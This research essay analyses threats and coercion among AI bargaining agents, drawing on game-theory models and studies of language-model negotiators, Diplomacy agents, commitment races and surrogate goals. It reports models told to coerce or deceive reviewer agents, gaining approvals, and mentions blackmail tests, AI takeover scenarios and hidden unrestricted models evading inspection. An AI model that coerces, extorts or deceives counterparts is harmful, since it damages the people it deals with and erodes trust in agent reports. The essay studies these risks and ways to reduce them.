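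It is impractical for a program to cooperate only with identical copies of itself, since one extra space in the other program's code would end the cooperation. More flexible programs have to predict what unfamiliar code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can do this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They collected 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

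A boycott of threateners that relied on this reader could still exclude more harmless programs than hostile ones. If one program in ten is hostile and the reader judges 88 per cent of each kind correctly, 55 per cent of the programs it rejects are harmless. The strategies also came from a public library whose contributors, unlike an extortionist, had little reason to disguise them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Each agent could inspect its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some agents were told to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when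 agents relied more on how the opponent had played. Being able to read each other's programs did not guarantee cooperation: in a simulated population playing the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation and deception could each become established, and in a more complex game about collecting coins, the agents told only to earn as much as possible took over.

A bargaining agent built on a language model is much harder to read than these programs, because most of its decision procedure consists of billions of numerical weights. Access to the weights still helps. In Kaplan's experiment, measurements of the model's internal activity changed steadily with the share of harmful training data, even while its answers looked unchanged. But few owners will give a rival such access. They might instead put the model inside a short, readable program that blocks certain actions, such as posting a bond that the agent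 would forfeit if it failed to punish a refusal. The counterpart would still have to check that the agent is running this program and has no other way to act.

### Agents told that they are alike

An agent that cannot read its counterpart's code may still know that the two usually make the same decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Both players initially intend to defect. If one believes that, when it switches to cooperation, the other will also switch with probability *b*, it expects 2*b* from switching and 1 from still defecting, so switching is better when *b* exceeds 1/2. This argument is controversial because one player's choice does not cause the other's, but some language models endorse it.

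In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 and less as the score rose further.

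The models were much less sensitive to where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told them it was based on one of ten sources, from moral dilemmas to random coin tosses. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B gave much less weight to scores from random sources, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100 per cent. Models that judged similarity for themselves also tended to overrate it. On a set of very hard academic questions, pairs of models often gave different answers but still rated each other as highly similar. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores.

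Similarity is also a weaker reason to give up threats than to cooperate. In the earlier population model, two threateners take 4 from each other, so neither would gain if both stopped. If the victim of each successful threat also loses a further 1 that the threatener doesn't receive, two threateners lose 1 each. A threatener that stops alone loses 5, and one that stops together with its counterpart loses nothing. It should therefore stop only if 5(1 − *b*) is less than 1, which requires a similarity above 80 per cent.

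### A constitution that both sides can check

The same problems arise between states, with far more at stake. MacAskill and Davidson tell a story about two rival countries. In the version with the better outcome, country B has less reason to threaten country A's data centres because it has verified the jointly negotiated constitution that A's AI systems follow.

Verification would have to cover the systems' behaviour as well as the text. B's experts would want to write their own tests and keep them secret, so that A could not train its systems to pass them. Passing a few hundred tests would not be enough, because obeying a single order to overthrow a government would be a disaster, and the real situation is difficult to imitate convincingly. Inspectors would therefore also want access to the models' internals.

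The inspectors would then have to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. They could compute a short digital fingerprint of the approved weights and compare it with that of the weights running in A's data centres, using hardware that both countries trust. The check would also have to cover prompts, tools and later training, and each update would require another inspection. Establishing that A has no other system is the hardest step. A could run the approved model in its ministries and an unrestricted one in a secret facility, so inspectors would also have to account for the country's advanced chips.

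Country A, which is six months ahead, has reason to refuse much of this, because access that lets B check a model may also let B copy it. A neutral body could run the tests and release only the results, if both sides trusted it. Pardo's result about preferences suggests that inspections could be occasional if they were conclusive.

### When others can see that an agent is harmless

A visible aversion to threats may attract threats from others. In the earlier example, where B retaliated half the time when punished, A gained from a threat only if B yielded more than half the time. If A learns that B has a blanket aversion and never retaliates, the threshold falls to one third. A now gains from threatening targets that yield between a third and half of the time, which it would have left alone before.

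No experiment seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who found that agents of every type earned most when they played against agents instructed not to deceive or exploit. They describe the exploitation as moderate. But those cooperative agents often wrote programs that defended them against their opponent's tactics, and an agent without such defences might do worse.

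An owner could try to hide an agent's aversion to threatening others, but that becomes harder as verification improves. If owners can easily and reliably prove that their agents retaliate, owners of agents that retaliate will do so, because the proof deters attackers. An attacker can then infer that an agent without such proof probably does not retaliate.

An agent that will not retaliate is better protected if its owner can show that it will not yield to threats either, because threatening it then loses money. The owner would then have to prove both traits, and the refusal to yield is harder to test because the tester has to make threats that the agent believes.

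## Do agents that avoid threats reduce coercion in practice?

An agent that never threatens removes one source of threats from a group, but the other members may threaten more often once they notice that it never retaliates. They may also threaten less often, because fewer of their interactions turn hostile. Theory allows for both outcomes, so only experiments can show which happens.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

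Suppose an experimenter forms groups of eight agents in which none, two, four, six or all are averse to threatening others. The experimenter runs every agent on the same underlying model and assigns the aversion at random, so that averse agents don't bargain better or worse for some unrelated reason. The agents trade with one another over many rounds. Each can commit to hurting another at some cost to itself, and each can refuse to deal. The experimenter counts the threats, the threats that work and the deals, and calculates the group's total earnings minus losses from punishment and spending on protection.

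Making some agents averse to threatening lowers a group's threat rate even if the other agents behave as before. For example, if ordinary agents threaten in 40 per cent of their dealings and half the group becomes averse, the group's rate falls to 20 per cent. A measured rate of 26 per cent would mean that the remaining ordinary agents had started to threaten in 52 per cent of their dealings, and a rate of 14 per cent would mean that they had cut back to 28 per cent. The experimenter therefore has to count the ordinary agents' threats separately to see whether their behaviour changed.

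How much a fall in threats helps the group depends on how often targets yield. In the basic game, only punished refusals destroy anything (12 each), so 20 fewer threats per 100 dealings save 24 if targets yield nine times in ten, but 120 if they yield half the time. To predict the benefit, the experimenter would need to know how members respond to pressure. *SODE* (2026) proposes measuring how much less an agent cooperates with extortionate partners than with generous ones, which could help.

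An experiment would have to test blanket and targeted aversion in separate groups. Each group would need one or two agents programmed to attack first, because without an aggressor or a misunderstanding, agents of the two kinds would behave identically. Members of a group influence one another, so a group of eight agents counts as a single observation. If the share of dealings that end in agreement varies between similar groups with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the experimenter needs about 63 groups of each mix to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two mixes. Testing nine mixes, four for each kind of aversion and one without any, would take 567 groups.

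Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether agents that avoid threats reduce coercion, although it would be easy to miss one in such a new field. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists coercion and extortion among the ways AI agents could come into conflict, and cooperative dispositions among the research directions that might help. It also calls for more open-ended simulations of many agents.

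The nearest design comes from Willis and colleagues, who varied the share of "collective" and "selfish" strategies in groups of 4 to 256 players. In the public goods game, total payoffs for the strategies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40 per cent, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well even in entirely selfish groups. In the game that needs a minimum number of contributors, groups did best when about half the strategies were collective, because larger shares contributed more than necessary. These players could neither threaten nor talk, but if threat-averse agents behave at all similarly, an experiment that compared only groups without such agents and groups made up entirely of them would miss most of the important effects.

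*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) compares groups with and without agents that persistently defect. In a five-round prisoner's dilemma, the groups differed in cooperation and average payoff throughout. With that game's payoffs, a defector that meets a steady cooperator lowers the average from 3 to 2.5, but if the partner starts defecting too, the average drops to 1. Other agents' reactions to a defector can therefore lower payoffs more than the defection itself, and the same could be true of threats.

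### Coercing a reviewer

Direct evidence on coercion comes from *Inter-Agent Influence*, in which Smith, Guo and colleagues had one agent, A, try to influence another, B. They know of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents. In three of their settings, B reviews a request it has good reason to reject: a product feature that doesn't fully comply with European privacy law, faulty code, or a research report with undisclosed departures from its registered plan.

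The researchers told A to win approval by coercion and gave it tools that could make B worse off or put a named person at risk of harm. In the control runs, A presented the request neutrally and accepted B's first decision. Six models played A and three played B, usually with 100 runs for each pair in each scenario and condition. B approved about 8 per cent of requests in the control runs. The table shows how many percentage points coercion added to that rate.

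| Setting | Runs where A made a threat | All runs where A had the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Code review | +30.2 | +13.9 |
| Research report review | +30.6 | +8.6 |
| All three together | +14.96 | +5.72 |

The right-hand column shows how many more approvals an owner gets by ordering an agent to coerce. It includes runs where A refused or only argued. The other column covers only runs in which A made a threat, did not change its request and said nothing false. In the privacy review, neither figure differs detectably from zero.

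Smith and colleagues attribute the lower figures for code and reports largely to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused to coerce in 95 per cent of its runs. But averaged over the other five models, the effect of the instruction rises only from 13.9 to 18.2 points in code review and from 8.6 to 9.7 in report review, so most of the gap must have another source. It may come from selection, since the stricter rules kept 20 per cent of the coercion runs and 91 per cent of the control runs. The coercion runs that were kept may have been unusual in other ways, such as coming from pairs in which B was easier to win over.

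Smith and colleagues therefore calculated a third estimate from all the runs by dividing the effect of the instruction, 5.9 points, by the increase in how often A threatened, 0.62. The result is about 9.5 points. This assumes that the instruction affects B only through threats, but even when A had the instruction and made no threat, B approved more often than in the control runs. Part of the reason is that control runs ended at B's first decision, whereas with the instruction, A could continue after a rejection and give B more chances to change its mind. Correcting for approvals without a threat lowers the estimate to about 6 points. At B's first reply, the instruction had raised approvals by only 0.7 points.

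Models that threatened more did not win approval more often, which suggests that threats did not cause most of the approvals. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened and won approval in 18 per cent of its coercion runs. Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98 per cent of its runs and also won approval in 18 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in every run and won approval in 13 and 12 per cent. These models differ in other ways too, including how well they argue, so the comparison cannot show how often Kimi would have won approval without threats. It does show that an agent that almost never threatens can win approval as often as agents that rely on threats.

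B's explanations also support this. When B rejected a request after a threat, it named the coercion in 80 per cent of cases and said in 77 per cent that the coercion had no bearing on its assessment. Of B's 943 approvals after a threat, 99.7 per cent came either in its first reply or after A had also argued its case. B's approval messages mention the threats or their consequences in 71 sentences, none of which gives them as a reason to approve.

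Smith and colleagues suggest that B may have approved because of the arguments alone, or that the arguments may have let it give in without appearing to back down, as people and governments often do. A model's stated reasons are weak evidence for either explanation. Coercion raised approvals in the code review, even though B had instructions there to treat urgency and organisational consequences as irrelevant to its judgement. It did not raise approvals in the privacy review, where B had more room to interpret the rules.

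The threat counts are somewhat uncertain. The automatic grader counted as a threat any statement that rejection would have bad consequences for B or a third party, which would include some warnings. Human annotators agreed with the grader on whether a threat was present 82 per cent of the time. They confirmed only 43 per cent of the refusals it flagged, so the 95 per cent refusal figure for Sonnet is an upper limit. But Sonnet made a threat in only 4 of its 2,240 coercion runs across all settings, so there is little doubt that it avoided threats.

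An agent that gives up threats may still use other methods that work better than threats. Telling agents to persuade raised approvals by 18.9 points, and telling them to deceive raised approvals by 31.2. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever threatened anyone, but it refused to deceive in only 1 per cent of runs, compared with 69 per cent for Sonnet. If developers train agents only to avoid threats, and owners still push for results, the agents may lie more, and a group could record less coercion without being better off.

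### Holding out for a meeting slot

In the fourth setting, neither side had authority over the other. Two assistants had to arrange a one-hour meeting for two team leads. Each team lead's preferred slot clashed with something in the other's calendar, and only one slot suited both. Assistant A scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting. The table shows how the negotiations ended.

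| Instruction to A | A's preferred slot | Slot acceptable to A | No meeting | A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Under coercion, A won its preferred slot far more often but gained almost nothing on average, because so many negotiations failed. The pair as a whole lost a great deal. If B's results count in the same way, the two scores add up to 1 when the assistants agree on either side's preferred slot or on the shared one, and to 0 when there is no meeting. The total therefore fell from about 1 to about 0.55. As in the basic game, all the waste came from failure. (The scores treat a badly timed meeting as no worse than none, which a busy team lead might dispute.)

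The figure of 44.7 per cent probably overstates how many deals coercion prevents. The coercion runs mistakenly stopped after 8 messages instead of 12, when every failed negotiation was still open. The instruction also forbade A to concede or propose alternatives. Some of the failures are therefore due to A's refusal to compromise, which also explains why persuasion led to so many failures without any threats.

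The results for individual models help to separate the two. The next table shows how much the instruction to coerce changed A's average score.

| A | Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Against Gemma 4 31B | Against GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.35 | +0.40 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.32 | +0.43 | +0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.13 | +0.48 | +0.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.29 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
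| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.50 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

The two Claude models hardly ever made threats, yet they gained about as much as Kimi against the two softer targets by refusing to concede. Grok lost ground against all three targets. Smith and colleagues also found that each kind of coercion they tracked was associated with a lower score for A in this setting, and that runs without a threat did at least as well as runs with one. Agents may threaten more when a negotiation is already going badly, so this does not prove that the threats caused the failures. But the Claude models evidently bargained very hard despite their aversion to threats, and they still lost deals by doing so.

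The outcome depended more on the target than on anything A did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up the slot in 13 per cent of the coercion runs, Gemma in 79 per cent and GPT-5.4 mini in 73 per cent. Most of the other runs ended without a meeting. These figures allow a rough prediction for a group. If a share *m* of A's counterparts behave like Sonnet and the rest like the average of the other two, coercion yields A about 0.76 − 0.63*m*. Fair negotiation yields 0.51, so coercion yields less once *m* exceeds about 40 per cent.

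The results could be quite different in a real group, where a target could deal with someone else or warn the others, and a coercer could learn whom to leave alone. The pairs in this study had no such options and never met again. Their owners had also ordered the coercion, so the study tested how well agents coerce on request, whereas Manager Coercion Bench and the blackmail experiments test whether they do so without being told to. Smith and colleagues also did not control for whether the models recognised that they were being tested.

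### Punishing broken agreements

A group experiment that predates language-model agents comes closer to the missing design, although it concerns broken promises rather than threats. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their word. DeepMind's agents learned the game from human play and then through reinforcement learning. They could make formal agreements about the next turn, either to leave each other's territory alone or to carry out an exact joint plan.

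Agents that could make binding agreements won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. When agreements were no longer binding, agents that broke them whenever it was to their advantage won two to three times as often as agents that always kept them. Kramár and colleagues then tried two kinds of agent as defences. The first stopped making agreements with anyone who had broken one. The second, called a sanctioning agent, also spent the rest of the game trying to make the offender lose.

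They tested every mix, with one to six agreement-breakers among the seven players. Refusing further agreements with the breakers greatly reduced their advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctioning them worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered the breakers, the breakers won much less often than the sanctioning agents did. As in the population models, the defence's effectiveness depended on how many agents took part.

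The breakers in these games cheated for even a slight gain and so provoked everyone early. Kramár and colleagues therefore tuned a single breaker to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It learned to wait until it had much to gain and its opponents were too weak to retaliate effectively. With the peace agreements, it kept 99.8 per cent of its promises. In the few games where it broke one, it did so at turn 82 of 101 on average and won about 53 per cent of the time. Overall, it won only 1.7 per cent more often than the sanctioning agents.

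### Does this favour a targeted aversion?

Agents with either kind of aversion could use the first defence, refusing new agreements, because this withholds nothing the other side is owed. The second defence, sanctioning, requires an agent to harm an offender deliberately. An aversion to both threats and harm would rule it out, while a targeted aversion would allow it if breaking an agreement counts as an attack. Sanctioning protected honest agents better, so the study gives the targeted version some support.

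That support is weaker than it looks, partly because the sanctioning agents retaliated without announcing it first. The experiment therefore does not show what a deterrent threat adds, and an agent averse only to making threats could have done exactly the same.

The sanctioning agents were also close to vengeful. They chose moves that maximized their own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's. Such an agent would give up 5 percentage points of its own chance to lower the offender's by 6, even when there was nobody left to deter. A targeted aversion permits retaliation but does not require it, so an agent with one could punish much less than these agents did.

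Diplomacy understates how much punishing others can hurt the punisher, because only one player can win. When punishment lowers the offender's chance of winning, the other players' chances rise, including the punisher's. In a market, punishment can leave everyone poorer. A game with a roughly fixed total also cannot show whether a group is better off when its members punish, which the missing experiment would have to measure. Even in Diplomacy, sanctioning hurt the agents that did it when many agents broke their agreements. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only nearly stable, since its members can gain by no longer punishing or by breaking agreements themselves.

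Finally, the agents always knew who had broken an agreement, because the agreements were formal and the moves were public. Language models playing Diplomacy negotiate in ordinary messages instead. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) uses another model to decide what a player promised and whether it broke the promise, and counts indirect violations and failures to act. Two players could easily disagree about whether one of these broke a promise, and an agent that punishes for the rest of the game never corrects a mistake.

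For most of the models in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, messages became more aggressive as relations between the players worsened. The correlation was strong, but it does not show which came first. The order matters when choosing between a targeted aversion and a blanket one, because only the targeted one loosens as others behave worse. To compare the two, researchers could rerun the DeepMind games with imperfect information about who broke an agreement. The games would also need outcomes in which the whole group can gain or lose, and some sanctioning agents that announce the penalty in advance.

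## Is it better to change the threatener, the target or the rules?

An agent that will not threaten mainly protects other people, while its owner gives up what threats would have earned. Those who stand to lose from threats can also protect themselves. The owner of a likely target can build an agent that refuses to yield, or one that makes failed threats harmless. Whoever runs the marketplace can change the rules for how agents deal with each other.

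### Refusing to yield

As in Parfit's desert-island example, A has no reason to threaten B if it knows that B will refuse. B's owner can adopt this policy without anyone's help and is the first to benefit from it. (The effect on other possible targets came up earlier, where resistance was a public good.)

B's policy of refusing works only if A believes it before committing to the threat. Suppose that in the basic game B always refuses, but A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is bluffing. A then expects to gain 0.4 from threatening, so it makes the threat and carries it out. A loses 2 and B loses 10. If A committed before hearing of the policy, the policy prevents nothing and only increases B's loss.

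B can reduce the damage a little by refusing only often enough to make threatening unprofitable. If B yields 30 per cent of the time, A still loses 0.2 on average by threatening, and if A threatens anyway, B's average loss falls from 10 to 8.2. The same idea works much better when two agents are dividing something. Suppose X and Y have 10 units to share and get nothing if they fail to agree. Y thinks an even split is fair, but X demands 6. If Y accepts this demand 80 per cent of the time, X expects 4.8, less than the 5 it would get by asking for half. X therefore has no reason to demand 6, and if it does so anyway, they still reach a deal four times out of five.

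Language models do not, by default, choose carefully which threats to refuse. In preliminary tests reported in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) found that some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. They guess that this is because pointless threats are rare in training text, and because someone who makes an odd threat usually has reason to think the target would mind.

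### Hurrying to commit first

B's refusal deters A only if A learns of it in time, so B has a reason to commit to refusing as early as possible. A also has a reason to commit to its threat before B can commit to refusing. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, calls this a commitment race. In their hurry, both sides may commit before they have thought carefully or know whom they will be dealing with.

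In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Suppose the resource is worth 10. If neither AI locks in a demand, they split it evenly. If only one does, the other accepts the remaining 4. If both do, they fight, and each ends up at −10. Locking in is then better than waiting only if the other side has less than a 1/15 chance of locking in too. If each side locks in with exactly that probability, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and they fight in 1 of every 225 negotiations. If they can demand 9 instead of 6, the threshold rises to 4/15 and they fight about 7 per cent of the time, so races are more dangerous when the winner can take nearly everything.

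An AI could instead commit to demanding 60 per cent unless the other has locked in an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts this is enough. An AI might prefer an unconditional commitment if it expects a rival to demand more on learning that it will back down. A compulsory waiting period, during which either side may withdraw, would reveal incompatible demands before they became binding. But somebody has to enforce the waiting period, and each side may hold out for the other to withdraw first.

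Sufficiently intelligent systems might avoid such races on their own. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent can resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. A more modest claim remains, that the proposed method can stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

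### Making failed threats harmless

A surrogate goal leaves the target as willing to yield as before but changes what the threatener destroys if the target refuses. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

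In the basic game, B's owner would make B as averse to A burning 2 as to the attack, in which B loses 10.

| | Threat to attack | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain if B yields | 4 | 4 |
| A's loss if B refuses | 2 | 2 |
| Owner's loss if B yields | 4 | 4 |
| Owner's loss if B refuses | 10 | 0 |

A's expected gain is the same for both threats, so it has no reason to demand more or less than before. Each failed threat wastes 2 instead of 12, and if B yields half the time, its owner's average loss falls from 7 to 2.

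In the scheme as described, A has no reason to prefer the harmless threat either. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making B care slightly more about the surrogate. If B yields as often to a threat to burn 1.9 as to the threat of an attack that would lose A 2, A loses 0.1 less whenever a threat fails. B's owner could also make B less likely to yield to ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues decided against this because a threatener might overlook the surrogate goal, and B's changed behaviour could then do harm.

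Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Another kind is renegotiation, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops for agents that bargain by submitting programs. The agents make their usual demands, and if these clash, they switch to an outcome that both prefer to the one they would otherwise have reached. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under renegotiation they keep these demands, but if they fail to agree, each attempts a takeover without the device, which is still a bad outcome but better than doomsday.

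Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a numerical example based on Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Before playing, they agree to treat their choices of "dare" or "swerve" as tokens that determine what they actually do. If both choose "dare", a lottery makes them both really dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, so each expects −2. If only one chooses "dare", the other makes a larger concession than in the original game and the first player gives the other 3 in return, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both choose "swerve", each gets 4.

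The token game changes every payoff *v* in the original game to 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the strategic structure is the same and each player should choose as before. Two players who both expect to win by daring would never agree to toss a coin over who swerves, because each expects to do worse under the coin toss. But both can accept the token game, since neither has to revise its expectations.

Safe Pareto improvements of this kind do not always exist. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that they become much more common in randomly generated games when the players can pay each other. If the players can also sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the tokens, an improvement exists in nearly every game where their interests are not completely opposed.

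All these methods are designed to preserve bargaining power, including an extortionist's. If B used to hand over the prize nine times in ten, it still does. A surrogate goal removes only the destruction that accompanies extortion, whereas refusing to yield would end the extortion itself, at A's expense. Surrogate goals are therefore easier for A to accept, but less attractive to anyone who wants to stop A from getting the prize through extortion.

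### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios to test whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, the company threatens instead to burn as much money as the rumours would have cost the restaurant. The researchers sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario and checked whether the model gave in equally often to both versions.

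They compared a simple prompt explaining the surrogate goal with two more elaborate methods. The first fine-tuned the model to respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones. The second used three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten text. In the last step the model could not see that the original threat was harmless. Seeing this might have made it less inclined to yield.

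Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and more than 10 for a simple prompt without step-by-step reasoning. An agent given that prompt might waste its owner's resources on preventing fires unrelated to extortion.

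These results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation models, and GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method gave results for only 55 scenarios. Oesterheld and colleagues also had to instruct the models not to give in to pointless threats, because it's impossible to tell whether a model that gives in to every threat has a surrogate goal. More importantly, the scenarios had only a target. Nobody has yet shown that an AI agent wanting to extort something would notice a target's surrogate goal, believe it was real and switch to the harmless threat.

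### Why agents might not agree to it

Agents can fail to adopt a safe Pareto improvement even though it benefits everyone by definition. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent may worry that others will bargain harder once they know it is willing to adopt one. The sides may also insist on different improvements, which leads to a new dispute like the original one.

The race for a resource worth 10 shows how harder bargaining can cancel the benefit. Suppose the two AIs agree that if they collide, meaning both have locked in a demand for 6, they will walk away with nothing instead of fighting. Both would gain if they kept locking in demands as rarely as before. But a collision now does less harm, so locking in a demand is worthwhile as long as the other side's chance of doing so is below 1/5, up from 1/15. If both raise their chance of locking in to 1/5, they collide in one negotiation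 out of 25 instead of one in 225. Each then gets 4.8 on average, slightly less than the 4.93 it got when collisions led to war. An aversion to threats can have the same effect, because two agents that will never fight have less to fear from a deadlock.

Agents therefore need assurance that the safety net has not raised the other side's demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if its counterpart had stayed out of the agreement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. An agent that asks for 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have asked for only 50 if it had known the counterpart would stay out, meets the first condition and violates the second.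 It is not yet clear whether the second is necessary.

Both conditions are hard to verify because they concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances. Surrogate goals may avoid part of the problem if an owner adopts them before making any other bargaining decisions and then leaves those decisions to the agent. The agent then really wants to avoid the surrogate threats, so it has no reason to provoke them with inflated demands. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead uses commitments that others can verify afterwards.

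Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal after a war had left no humans to ask for approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human.

Its agenda includes tests for several such mistakes. Some would check whether a model endorses commitments that exclude safe Pareto improvements, even when a user asks for them, and whether it fails to suggest an improvement that would clearly help. Others would check whether it misunderstands the concept, reasons badly about other parties' incentives, is overconfident on disputed points, or rushes a decision when it has time to learn more. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other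 agents. *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning* sets out a workflow for the tests and a rough standard for which failures are unambiguously bad. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), by the summer the group had posted a brief report on its first tests and begun building a benchmark of how well models reason about the subject, but a lack of staff was limiting progress.

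### Changing the rules

Rules can make cooperation worthwhile even for agents with no scruples. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), the source of the reputation scores given earlier, compared four ways of doing this in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. Six language models, each told to maximise its own points, played in every combination.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, they changed partners but could see past behaviour. Under mediation, players could let a third party act for them according to a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone had delegated. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the next table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is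 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rules | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation (also former partners' records) | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
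| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition made behaviour slightly worse without such rules and much better with them. This is encouraging if you worry that selection will favour ruthless agents, although the simulation included only these six models. Under the reputation rule, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history.

Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, so part of its score came at the expense of others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice.

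*CoopEval* measures cooperation, but not how often models threatened each other or whether the rules would stop an extortionist. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of rule can sustain cooperation among rational players if the players can see enough of the past and are likely enough to meet again. In their proofs, if anyone stops cooperating, the whole group goes back to playing as it would have without the rules. That penalty leaves nobody worse off than if cooperation had never begun, so an agent averse to threats could usually apply it.

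The same proof is of little help to a target of extortion, because it guarantees improvements only on what the players would otherwise have had. In the basic game, when B yields nine times in ten, A expects to gain 3.4 and B to lose 4.6. Both would sign a contract under which B pays A 4 to leave it alone. Such a contract eliminates the waste, but B still pays A because of the threat.

To stop A from profiting at all, a third party has to be able to punish A without its consent. An expected fine above 3.4 is enough here, so if the third party detects half of all threats, the fine has to exceed 6.8. Like an internal penalty, the fine has to grow with the prize.

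### Which measures work together

Suppose again that B would normally yield nine times out of ten. The next table compares the measures when they work and after a typical failure. Each entry gives the average result for A, then for B's owner.

| Measure | When it works | Typical failure | After that failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.4, −4.6 | | |
| A is averse to threats | 0, 0 | A threatens anyway | +3.4, −4.6 |
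| B refuses to yield | 0, 0 | A has already committed | −2, −10 |
| B has a surrogate goal | +3.4, −3.6 | A ignores it | +3.4, −4.6 |
| A third party fines threats | 0, 0 | Nobody detects them | +3.4, −4.6 |

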